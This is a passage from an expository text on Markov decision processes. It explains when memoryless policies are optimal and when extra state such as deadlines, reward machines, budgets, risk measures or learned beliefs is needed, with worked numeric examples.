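The difficulty arises when the weight on a reward depends on how far away it is, because the weights shift as time passes. The exception is what Strotz calls the "harmony case", in which the person discounts at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person confirms the earlier plan.

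Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human choices, lacks this property. It gives a reward after a delay of d the weight 1/(1 + κd), for a constant κ. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse their choice when the $100 is available at once. With κ = 1 per day, the $110 is at first worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the person prefers to wait. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55 and the $100 is worth 100, so the person takes the $100. With a constant discount factor γ per day, the person would wait in both cases if γ were above about 0.91 and in neither if it were below.

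Lattimore and Hutter give the exact condition for agreement. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the planner at time k puts on a reward at time t. Successive planners agree in every environment if and only if

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

where αₖ is a constant that may differ from planner to planner. Each planner's weights must therefore be the first planner's weights multiplied by a single number. If the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition.

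A fixed lifetime, where rewards count fully up to a set date and not at all afterwards, also meets this condition, provided a restarted planner can see the date.

In the worst case, disagreement between an agent's plans at different steps can prevent it from ever achieving anything. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that values rewards at the present step and the next one equally, and ignores all later ones. It can stop and collect 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step, it plans to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it plans to wait for the 3/4 instead. It keeps waiting forever and receives nothing. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it waits twice and collects 3/4.

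Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth discount in the same way as the agent that never collects. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes the programs serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like these. They also prove that the loss is limited when discounting is almost consistent, so rounding errors in an exponential discount factor cannot make an agent fail in this way.

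A discount factor that changes over time has a similar effect. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) give an agent the choice between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to take the 110. By step 1 the factor has dropped to 0.75, so the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and the agent switches to the 100.

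Gan and colleagues treat the agent at each step as a separate player who knows how later players will discount. They look for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. In one of their examples, a player would stay where it is if it and all later players had a discount factor of 0.1, and would move to a second state if they all had a factor of 0.8. But a player with 0.1 followed by players with 0.8 takes an immediate reward of 4 and moves to a third state, because it knows that its successors would not stay. Such equilibria always exist, but no algorithm can determine in polynomial time, for every problem, whether one of them begins with a given action, although ordinary discounted problems can be solved in polynomial time.

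Remembering the old plan would not be enough to restore agreement. Strotz argues that it is not rational to follow a plan just because it used to be the best. One remedy is to precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz did this by taking his nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, which lost him some interest. The other is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow, which requires forecasting one's later choices but not remembering earlier ones.

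### Waiting for ever

Without discounting, planners can fail even if they all have the same goal. The undiscounted case matters in practice because recent work on training large language models by reinforcement learning does not discount rewards, as Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*.

Suppose that an agent can "go", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or "wait", which gives nothing and changes nothing. With γ = 1, the optimal value V* is 1, and the Bellman equation compares

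go: 1 + 0 = 1

wait: 0 + V* = 1

Waiting keeps the full value because the agent can still go later, but an agent that always waits receives nothing. Lee and Ryu use an example of this kind to show that a policy can choose a highest-valued action in every state without being optimal. If γ were 0.9, waiting would be worth only 0.9, so the agent would go.

Restarted planners can keep an agent waiting forever, even though each planner has an optimal plan. The first planner may choose "wait once, then go", which is worth 1. For the second, going now is optimal, as Bellman's principle guarantees, but "wait once, then go" is equally good. If every planner breaks the tie by waiting, the agent never goes.

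Discounting ruled this out in the earlier proof because the term subtracted from W(s₀), γⁿE[W(sₙ)], shrinks to 0 as n grows. Without discounting, that term stays at 1 for the agent that always waits, so it cancels all of W(s₀).

*Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) gives the extra condition for problems in which rewards are never negative. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing. A thrifty policy always takes actions that preserve the optimal value. A policy is equalizing if

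γᵗE[ V*(sₜ) ] → 0 as t → ∞

so that the reward still to be had eventually vanishes. Waiting for ever is thrifty but not equalizing. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits these conditions to Dubins and Savage and to Hordijk.

The planner doesn't need memory to stop waiting, since "go" is itself a memoryless policy. Feinberg credits Blackwell and Krylov with proving that stationary optimal policies exist in total-reward problems with finitely many states and actions. The planner only needs a better way to break ties. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, the chance that it is still waiting after n steps is 1/2ⁿ, so it eventually goes with probability 1.

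Lee and Ryu consider policies that give every action a positive chance. When rewards are never negative, these policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimal value, but negative rewards can prevent this. In another state of their example, staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives −1. An agent with any fixed positive chance of leaving will eventually leave, so its value is −1.

### Persistence without a stored intention

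The restarted builder resumes work on the wall after every interruption and repairs damage, as though it were keeping a resolution. No resolution passes from one planner to the next, but the work continues because each planner gets the same reward function and the bricks stay where the last one put them.

Whether this counts as having a goal depends on how we define a goal. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, the builder has one, because it reaches the same result from different starting points and corrects for disturbances. The agent with the lookup table also has one, although it does no planning.

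If having a goal instead requires one agent to carry a commitment through time, the builder has no goal. Each planner aims at a finished wall, but these aims are connected only because the planners have the same rewards. Strotz similarly describes a person with changing preferences as "an infinity of individuals" over time.

The first reading is enough to predict how the wall will go up. With exponential discounting and an unchanged reward and model, a stored intention cannot improve on the best memoryless policy. It can help when successive planners disagree or break ties badly. An agent that stored the plan "wait once, then go" and had to follow it would collect the reward of 1. Lattimore and Hutter's agent would likewise collect 2/3 if it carried out its first plan instead of making a new one at every step.

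## Goals and criteria that need more than the current state

The theorem applies to an agent that maximises an expected discounted sum of rewards, with no end date, where each reward depends only on what happens in the current step. An agent that still sees the whole state and knows what its actions do may instead face a deadline, have to do things in a certain order, have to keep its costs under a limit, or dislike risk. Its best policy may then depend on something that the current state leaves out. A modeller can often fix this by adding the missing variable to the state, which is called state augmentation.

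### Deadlines

In the earlier example, an agent in A can try to reach the goal G directly or take a detour through B. Suppose now that only rewards within a fixed number of steps count. These are the values of each first move from A, if the agent acts optimally afterwards:

| Steps left | Direct first | Detour first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7250 | 0.8100 |
| 3 | 0.8645 | 0.8829 |
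| 4 | 0.8973 | 0.8895 |
| 5 | 0.9038 | 0.8901 |

With one step left, an agent that takes the detour cannot reach G in time. With two or three steps left, the detour is better because the move from B is so likely to succeed. With four or more, the agent has time to try the direct route first.

An agent that starts in A with four steps should therefore go direct once and then take the detour. This policy was not optimal without a deadline, but it is optimal with this deadline and has a value of 0.8973. The best policy that uses only the agent's location goes direct with a probability of about 0.18 each time and has a value of 0.8903.

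The missing variable is the number of steps left. In general, a modeller can add any variable z that follows a fixed rule,

z′ = f(z, s, a, s′)

where s′ is the next state. For a countdown, the rule is z′ = z − 1. Since z′ depends only on the current step, the pair (s, z) has the Markov property if s has it. If the reward also depends only on the pair and the action, the theorem applies again, with pairs in place of states.

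If a run ends at random, with the same chance of stopping at every step, the agent doesn't need to track elapsed time, because its prospects from a given state are the same however long it has been running. This constant chance of stopping is the second of Puterman and Chan's two interpretations of the discount factor. If the chance of stopping rises with age, as it does for a machine that wears out, the state has to include the age.

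### Goals about the order of events

Three tiles, X, M and Y, lie in a row. The agent starts on M and has to visit X and then Y. When it enters Y after visiting X, it gets a reward of 1 and the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The best plan is to move left once and then right twice, which is worth 0.81.

The agent has to go left the first time it is on M and right the second time. A deterministic policy that uses only the current tile cannot do this. It either always returns the agent to X or always returns it to Y, and earns 0. The best policy that uses only the current tile tosses a fair coin on M. The agent then finishes eventually, but the delays reduce the value to 0.572.

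One extra bit recording whether the agent has visited X restores the value to 0.81. Castling rights in chess similarly record relevant history that the position of the pieces doesn't show.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) turn this repair into a general method in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states. At each step, it uses a fixed rule to move to a new internal state in response to relevant events, such as "the agent has reached the coffee". Its internal state also determines how it rewards the agent.

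Toro Icarte and colleagues use the running example of an office in which an agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets the coffee. If the agent reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, the agent earns 1 and the run ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. The same move into the office can therefore earn 1 or 0, depending on where the agent has been. They show that the rewards are Markov again once the state is a pair (s, u) of the agent's surroundings and the machine's internal state. Any policy for these pairs has the same expected return in the combined MDP as in the original task.

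The machine stores much less than the history. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to find equipment, then dig up platinum or gold, and is rewarded only when it reaches a marketplace. The machine needs a starting state, one state for having the equipment, one for each metal, and one for the end. The agent's route to the mine does not affect the reward, so the machine does not record it.

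Some tasks need far more memory. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives "Don't revisit any state" as an example of a reward that depends on the path. In the labyrinth with seventeen open tiles, the machine would have to record which tiles the agent has visited. The set of visited tiles always includes the current tile, so there are up to 17 × 2¹⁶ = 1,114,112 combinations of current tile and visited set.

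A reward machine has only finitely many internal states, so it cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how often the agent has visited a tile. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes several extensions that add a stack or counters. With two or more counters, such a machine can carry out any computation that a computer can. The augmented problem then has infinitely many states, but under discounting that alone does not rule out an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. According to Ross, in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, Blackwell proved that such a policy exists if the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., each state has finitely many actions and the costs are bounded.

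### Tasks that no reward can single out

A task can also fail to fit an MDP even if the agent needs no memory to perform it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

One of the paper's examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent visits both states whatever it does. If some reward made both acceptable policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states would then be optimal too, although that policy is not acceptable. The proof of the theorem relied on choosing the best action separately in each state, and for the same reason a Markov reward cannot make the right action in one state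 depend on the action chosen in the other.

Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Each of the four acceptable policies is memoryless, so an agent could follow any of them without remembering its past moves. The difficulty is writing a reward that makes all four policies optimal and no others. Adding the direction of the first move to the state solves this, because the reward can then penalise a move in any other direction.

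Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The result does not depend on contrived cases, though environments this small are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

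If a reward only has to make a given stationary deterministic policy optimal, a Markov reward is always sufficient, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy.

Skalse and Abate describe a class of tasks that ordinary rewards handle badly, which they call modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether the agent obeys depends on what it could do as well as what it does. In any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses this task, so a memoryless policy is enough. But no single reward works in every environment, and to write one for a particular environment, the designer must know which states the agent can return from.

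### Limits on cost

Suppose there is one state and two actions. Working gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and resting gives neither. The agent wants the highest average reward, but its average cost may not exceed 0.5. Always working breaks this limit and always resting gives no reward, so the best deterministic stationary policy within the limit has an average reward of 0. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step averages 0.5, the most the limit allows. An agent that works at every second step also averages 0.5, so keeping track of time can replace randomizing.

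A limit on cost can make it necessary to choose actions at random, as the linear programme from the proof by frequencies shows. Without the limit, the best value lies at a corner of the set of possible frequencies, where the policy is deterministic. The limit cuts through this set and can create a new corner between two deterministic policies, where the policy randomises between actions.

In the A–B–G problem, for example, suppose the expected discounted number of direct attempts must be at most 1. Always going direct breaks this limit. The value rises with this number, so the best policies reach the limit exactly. A stationary policy can do this by going direct with probability 0.69 each time. A policy with memory can do it without randomizing, by going direct once and then taking the detour.

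Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum report in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that if a discounted problem with K such limits has a policy that meets them all, it has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most K more actions, counted over all states, than a deterministic policy. With one limit, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

Denardo and colleagues prove that the agent can also randomise just once, by drawing one of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies at the start and following it throughout. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. In the work example, the agent would toss a coin once and then either always work or always rest. Its expected cost is 0.5, but half of all runs have a cost of 1 at every step.

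Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If the limit must hold in every run, the state must include the remaining budget. For example, if each run allows at most one direct attempt, the best policy is "direct once, then detour", so the agent must know whether it has used its attempt.

With long-run averages, even a policy that randomizes at every step can fail. Suppose that an agent that stops working can never start again. If it has a fixed nonzero chance of stopping at each step, it will eventually stop, and its average pay will be 0. If it never stops, it exceeds the cost limit. A better policy is to stop at the first step with probability 0.5 and never stop after that, which gives an expected average of 0.5 for both pay and cost. This policy needs both randomization and a way to tell the first step from later ones.

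When an agent has several rewards and wants to maximise the smallest of their totals, it matters whether the criterion uses actual or expected totals. Skalse and Abate consider a choice between an action that gives one unit of a first reward and an action that gives one unit of a second, and suggest that the best choice may depend on how much of each the agent already has. That is right for actual totals. But they define the criterion using expected totals, and the frequency argument then shows that, for a given starting state, some stationary policy does as well as any other policy. With γ = 0.9, choosing between the actions with a fair coin at each step gives an expected total of 5 for each reward, whereas either deterministic stationary policy leaves one total at 0.

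The main result about such problems still holds. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate expected totals. Ranking policies by their smaller total does not follow a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases, and neither does giving one reward strict priority over another.

### Risk

An agent that maximises an expected total ignores how widely the total varies. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a certain 5 and an equal chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5.

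Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of risk. At a level of 50 per cent, it is the average total over the worst half of outcomes. Suppose the agent first receives either 0 or 10, each with probability 0.5, and then reaches a state S, where it chooses between 5 and the gamble. There is no discounting.

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 10 | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
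|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 5, 15 | 5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 10, 11, 21 | 5 |
| Safe | Gamble | 5, 10, 21 | 5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0, 11, 15 | 5.5 |

A policy that looks only at S has to act the same way after 0 as after 10, and it scores exactly 5 even if it randomises. The best policy gambles after 0 and takes the safe 5 after 10. Taking the 5 keeps an agent with 10 out of the worst half of outcomes. An agent with 0 is in the worst half either way, where only the average matters, and the gamble has the higher average.

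The missing variable is the reward so far. CVaR needs one more number, which the agent can fix at the start. For a level α, CVaR equals

max over w of { w − E[ max(0, w − total) ] / α }

Once w is fixed, the agent only has to minimize the expected amount by which its final total falls below w. To do this, it needs to know its current state and its total so far. In the example, w = 11 gives the best policy.

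A restarted planner would go wrong here if it lost the value of w. If it restarted in S with a total of 0 and computed CVaR from that point, it would get 5 for playing safe and 0 for gambling. It would therefore play safe, and the policy as a whole would score 5. The planners before and after the restart choose differently even though the rewards are unchanged and there is no discounting.

A designer may not be able to solve this problem by choosing a different reward either. Economists often describe caution with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this effect in general. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs the same way and γ is at least 0.5, their totals satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constants a and b > 0, so one total cannot be a curved function of the other.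 Skalse and Abate's intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on earlier gains.

Some cautious agents do not need to remember what they have earned. Under exponential utility without discounting, an agent that has earned c and goes on to earn x has utility 1 − e^(−k(c + x)), where k measures its caution. Since e^(−k(c + x)) = e^(−kc) × e^(−kx), and e^(−kc) is the same for every action, its past gains cannot change its choice, even though no Markov reward expresses its goal. With discounting, it must track the time step, because the same gamble has smaller stakes later.

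### Long-run averages

For a process that runs indefinitely, such as a factory or a queue, the natural objective is often the average reward per step,

(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n as n → ∞

If the average reward does not converge, the objective can be either its limit superior or its limit inferior. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal under either version, so the policy still needs only the current state.

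The discounted proof does not cover this case, since it relied on γ being below 1. Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, looks for a property that explains why such different objectives all have memoryless optima. Let φ be the payoff for an infinite sequence of rewards or other labels. Gimbert imposes two conditions. First, φ is prefix-independent, which means that adding or removing a finite stretch at the start never changes the payoff. Second, φ is submixing:

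φ(u₀v₀u₁v₁…) ≤ max { φ(u₀u₁…), φ(v₀v₁…) }

Here the u's and v's are finite stretches of two sequences, so the left side is the payoff for the two sequences shuffled together. The condition requires that this payoff never exceed the larger of the two sequences' own payoffs. Gimbert proves that in any finite MDP whose payoff meets both conditions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

If an agent sometimes takes action a in a state and sometimes action b, submixing lets it settle on one of them without doing worse. We can cut the agent's run at each visit to that state and sort the pieces by the action that began them. The pieces that began with a roughly make up a run of an agent that always takes a there, and likewise for b. The original run is a shuffle of these two runs, so submixing implies that it is no better than the better of them. The full proof removes actions one by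 one in this way.

The long-run average passes the test because the average of a shuffled sequence lies between the averages of its parts. The highest and lowest rewards that recur forever pass too. Gimbert also shows that applying any increasing function to such a payoff preserves both conditions. Since no finite stretch of past rewards can affect the long-run average, an agent that is cautious about that average therefore needs no record of them, unlike an agent that is cautious about its total reward.

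Suppose the payoff in the corridor is instead 1 if the agent visits both X and Y infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. This payoff is prefix-independent but not submixing, because a sequence of visits to X and a sequence of visits to Y each have a payoff of 0, while the two shuffled together have a payoff of 1. A deterministic policy that uses only the current tile always goes the same way from M, so it gets 0. The agent can get 1 by using one bit of memory to record which end it visited last, or by flipping a fair coin at M to choose a direction.

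Gimbert's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A discounted sum is not prefix-independent, because it depends heavily on the first few rewards, yet it has optimal policies that are deterministic and stationary.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, there may be no best deterministic stationary policy for average reward. Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the agent starts in state 1. In state i it can stay, for a reward of 1 − 1/i, or advance to state i + 1, for a reward of 0. A deterministic stationary policy either reaches some state i and stays there, for an average reward of 1 − 1/i, or always advances, for an average of 0. The average can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it.

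An agent that stays i times in each state i before advancing does reach it. By the time it leaves state n it has taken n(n + 3)/2 steps and earned n(n − 1)/2, so its average is

(n − 1) / (n + 3)

This is 0.69 after ten states, 0.96 after a hundred and more than 0.99 after a thousand. The agent can follow the policy by counting its stays in the current state. It could also use a clock, because the schedule is fixed.

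The agent can randomize instead of keeping a count. If it advances from state i with probability 1/i, it spends i steps in that state on average, so it takes about n²/2 steps to get through n states. It loses 1 on each advance and 1/i on each stay, which adds up to less than 2 per state on average. The average loss per step is therefore at most about 4/n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, and the long-run average reward is 1 with probability 1. This policy is stationary and uses only the current state. It works because the state's number records how far the agent has come.

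Randomising does not always help. *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (Fisher and Ross, 1968) gives a problem with infinitely many states in which an optimal policy exists and does better than every stationary policy, including randomised ones. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) cites a later example by Ross in which even randomised memoryless policies cannot come arbitrarily close to the best value.

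Mayr and Munday study such problems when the aim is to maximise the probability that the lower version of the long-run average is at least 0. They show that the agent in general needs both a step counter and a running total of its rewards, the same two variables that deadlines and risk require. Either one alone can fail, even with randomisation and any finite amount of extra memory. The result holds even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1 and no state has more than two successors.

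One also cannot always treat an average as the limit of discounted problems with γ close to 1. In an example from Ross, the agent pays a cost of 1 at each step, but in state i it can choose to pay nothing for the next i steps and then 2 at every step from then on. The lowest average cost is 1, which the agent gets by never making that choice. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to pay 1 for 138 steps, nothing for the next 138 and 2 from then on, so its average cost is 2. A discount factor closer to 1 delays the point at which the agent starts paying 2 but does not prevent it.

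Ross also gives conditions under which some deterministic stationary policy is again optimal. One sufficient condition is that, for some α > 0, every action in every state leads to the same particular state with probability at least α. A machine that may break down at any step, and is then replaced with a new one, meets this condition. The chance of a reset acts like the chance that a run ends, and Ross uses it to turn the average-cost problem into a discounted one with a discount factor of 1 − α.

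Stationary policies have stronger guarantees for undiscounted total reward when rewards are never negative. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, cites Blackwell's result that if the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ... and an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal. Orkin extends this to much larger state spaces, such as all the points on a line. There, if an optimal policy exists, then for any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy is optimal from a set of states with probability 1, though perhaps not from every state.

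The condition that an optimal policy exists can fail. The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example can stop and collect 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, depending on how long it waits. If it did not discount, it could always gain by waiting one more step, so no policy would be optimal, with or without memory.

### When the state is the whole history

A modeller who does not know which variable is missing can always let the state be the complete history. The Markov property then holds automatically, and any reward that depends on the past depends only on the state. But every policy also counts as memoryless, even one that uses the whole history, so the theorem that memoryless policies suffice remains true without ruling out any policy.

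Skalse and Abate mention tree-shaped MDPs, in which the agent can reach each state by only one path, so the state already reveals the entire history. Their result about risk does not apply to these MDPs, and a reward at the end of each path can express any attitude to the total reward.

What the theorem saves therefore depends on how much the modeller has to add. For the labyrinth with seventeen open tiles, the sizes are:

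| Information in the state | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Tile | 17 |
| Tile, and whether the agent has visited one particular tile | Up to 34 |
| Tile, and steps left before a 20-step deadline | 340 |
| Tile, and the set of tiles visited so far | Up to 1,114,112 |
| Complete record of 20 moves | About 1.1 trillion |

Adding one bit or a short countdown to the state still leaves a policy that fits in a small table. But if the state includes the full history, no state can occur twice in a run, so the agent never faces the same decision again. Abel and colleagues cite the growth in the number of histories as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

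The agent also has to observe the added variable. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from plain-language descriptions, calls the machine's internal states "external memory". That term is accurate if something outside the agent updates the machine and shows the agent its state. If the agent has to track the machine's state itself, it needs its own memory, even though the augmented problem has a memoryless solution.

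## Unknown environments and opponents

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its environment responds to each action, and that the response depends only on the current state. An agent may see the whole physical state but not know what its actions do, or it may share the environment with another agent whose choices depend on the past. In both cases, memory can raise the first agent's reward.

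### Two levers

An agent can pull either of two levers any number of times. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The agent does not know which is which, and both arrangements are equally likely. The levers never change, so there is only one physical state.

If the agent knew which lever was better, it could pull that one every time and earn 0.9 per pull, and memory could not improve on this. Without this knowledge, a policy that uses only the state must pull the left lever with some fixed probability p. It earns 0.1 + 0.8p per pull if the left lever is better and 0.9 − 0.8p if it is worse, so its average over the two cases is 0.5 for any p.

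Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, studied this problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. One of Robbins's rules is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. If the coins land heads with probabilities α and β, the long-run share of heads is

(α + β − 2αβ) / (2 − α − β)

The better lever wins with probability 0.9 and the worse one loses with probability 0.9, so after any pull the rule picks the better lever with probability 0.9. The next pull therefore wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent needs one bit of memory to store which lever it will pull next.

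More memory brings the average closer to 0.9. The agent can keep a counter that moves one step towards "left" after a win on the left or a loss on the right, and one step towards "right" otherwise. It pulls the left lever when the counter is nearer "left", and the right lever when it is nearer "right". A counter with four possible values gives a long-run average of 0.890, and one with six gives 0.899.

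These counters work well because the two levers have opposite odds. Robbins also gives a rule that reaches the better lever's average whatever the odds of the two levers. The agent pulls the lever with the higher average so far, except on a fixed schedule of increasingly rare trials, such as lever A on pulls 1, 10, 100 and so on, and lever B on pulls 2, 20, 200 and so on. Without the scheduled trials, bad luck could keep the agent on the worse lever forever. If the better lever loses on its first trial and the worse one wins on its first, the better lever's average is 0 and the worse lever's stays above 0, so the agent never tries the better one again.

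### Making knowledge part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the agent's knowledge to the state. The agent starts with a probability for each possible set of dynamics and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. The new state is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the current set of probabilities, or belief. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the Bellman equation for these pairs:

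V(s, b) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, b, a) is the average of the possible transition probabilities, weighted by b, and b′ is the agent's belief after it sees the move to s′. If the rewards are also unknown, as with the levers, the agent averages over them and learns from them in the same way.

In the two-lever problem, the odds that the left lever is better rise or fall by a factor of 9 with each result. If d is the number of results that favour the left lever minus the number that favour the right, the odds are 9ᵈ to 1. The agent can therefore store its belief as the integer d. If it always pulls the lever that is more likely to be better, its chances of winning on the first six pulls are 0.5, 0.82, 0.82, 0.878, 0.878 and 0.893.

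Every pull in this problem is equally informative, so the agent gives up nothing to learn. A different pair of levers shows how the equation weighs information against immediate reward. Suppose that the left lever pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6, while the right lever's probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The right lever is worth only 0.5 on the next pull, so an agent with γ = 0 never touches it. With γ = 0.9, always pulling left is worth 6. Another plan is to pull right once, stay there after a win and go left for good after a loss. A win raises the chance that the right lever is the 0.9 one to 90 per cent, so staying there is worth 8.2. The plan as a whole is worth

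0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 6) = 6.89

The agent gives up 0.1 in expected reward on the first pull because the result may change its later choices. The Bellman equation accounts for the benefit of this information only because the state includes the agent's belief.

According to *Knowledge is reward* (2021), the optimal policy for such a learner has the Markov property in the pair but not in the physical state alone. The pairs form an MDP with infinitely many states, as *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) notes, so the finite version of the theorem does not apply directly. But if each step has finitely many possible outcomes, the pairs that an agent can reach from a given belief can be numbered, so Blackwell's result for numbered states gives an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic in the pair. Finding that policy is still hard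 because, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, the equation is computationally intractable.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) builds the same kind of problem using the whole history instead of the belief. The belief is usually more compact, because different histories can lead to the same belief. For example, ten pulls of the two levers can produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories but only 11 values of d.

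Once an agent has learned the dynamics, its belief stops changing, so the pair of physical state and belief reduces to the physical state. The original theorem then applies, and the agent can discard its records. While the agent is still learning, the theorem applies only to the pair. The lever-puller needs its records during this period because the levers don't show what it has learned, whereas the wall showed the builder's progress. If its records were erased after every pull, it would start from even odds each time, and its expected reward would stay at 0.5 per pull.

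### Learning in weights and learning in memory

An agent can store what it learns in its policy or in a separate memory. In the first case, a training program changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine which action the agent takes in each state. In the second, the weights stay fixed and the agent updates a record that its policy reads along with the state.

The two arrangements can produce the same behaviour. For the levers, a table with a single entry, "pull left" or "pull right", is a memoryless policy. If a program changes the entry after every loss, the agent follows Robbins's rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. An agent with a fixed policy and one bit of memory can do the same. The table is a memoryless policy between updates, but the system as a whole is not memoryless, because the table's entry depends on earlier results.

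The difference matters once training stops. Suppose a designer trains a policy on one pair of levers, freezes the weights and deploys the policy on the same pair. It pulls the better lever every time and needs no memory. If someone then swaps the levers, the policy never adjusts and earns 0.1 per pull.

A designer could instead train one policy on many pairs, with the better lever on the left in half of them. No fixed choice of lever is good for all the pairs, so a frozen policy without memory still averages 0.5. Training can put a general method into the weights, such as counting the results and choosing the lever that has done better, but the agent must store the count for each new pair outside the weights.

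### When the environment is one of several

A designer may know which environments are possible but not how likely each one is. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different dynamics. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in, and it needs one policy for all of them. The two-lever example is a multi-environment MDP with two environments.

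A memoryless policy is enough for many goals when there is only one environment. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) shows that with two environments, even reaching a target can require infinite memory. In one example, an infinite-memory strategy reaches the target with a higher probability in both environments than any finite-memory strategy does. However, *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) proves that for every strategy and every margin of error, some finite-memory strategy comes within that margin. The construction copies the original strategy for a limited number of steps, then uses what the agent has learned to narrow down the list of environments. It repeats this with shorter lists and needs no memory once only one environment remains.

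The memory can still be very large. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives an example with 2n environments in n pairs. The agent first goes through n steps, each of which rules out one environment from a different pair. It then has n guesses at the true environment, just enough to try each one left. To be certain of success in every environment, it must remember which ones are left. There are 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty environments require 1,024 memory states.

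Memory can also help an agent that learns nothing, by letting it coordinate its own random choices. For example, an agent might have to act twice without observing anything. In one environment it gets a reward of 1 only if it goes left both times, and in the other only if it goes right both times. It aims to maximize its expected reward in whichever environment gives it less. If it tosses a coin once and remembers the result, it can go the same way twice and expect 0.5 in either environment. If it must toss a new coin at each step, it can guarantee only 0.25. In a single MDP with a visible state, the agent never needs to remember a coin toss in this way.

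Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) analyse this role of memory in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, for problems with a fixed number of steps in which the agent may see only part of the state and wants the highest expected reward in the worst environment. If the agent observes nothing and there are n environments, some optimal policy draws one of n fixed action sequences at the start and follows it. An agent with a clock and n memory states can do this by remembering which sequence it drew.

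Bovy and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger memory makes planning easier. When the agent observes nothing and has at least n memory states, deciding whether it can reach a given reward is NP-complete. If the problem also allows memories smaller than n by some fixed ratio, it becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and may be harder.

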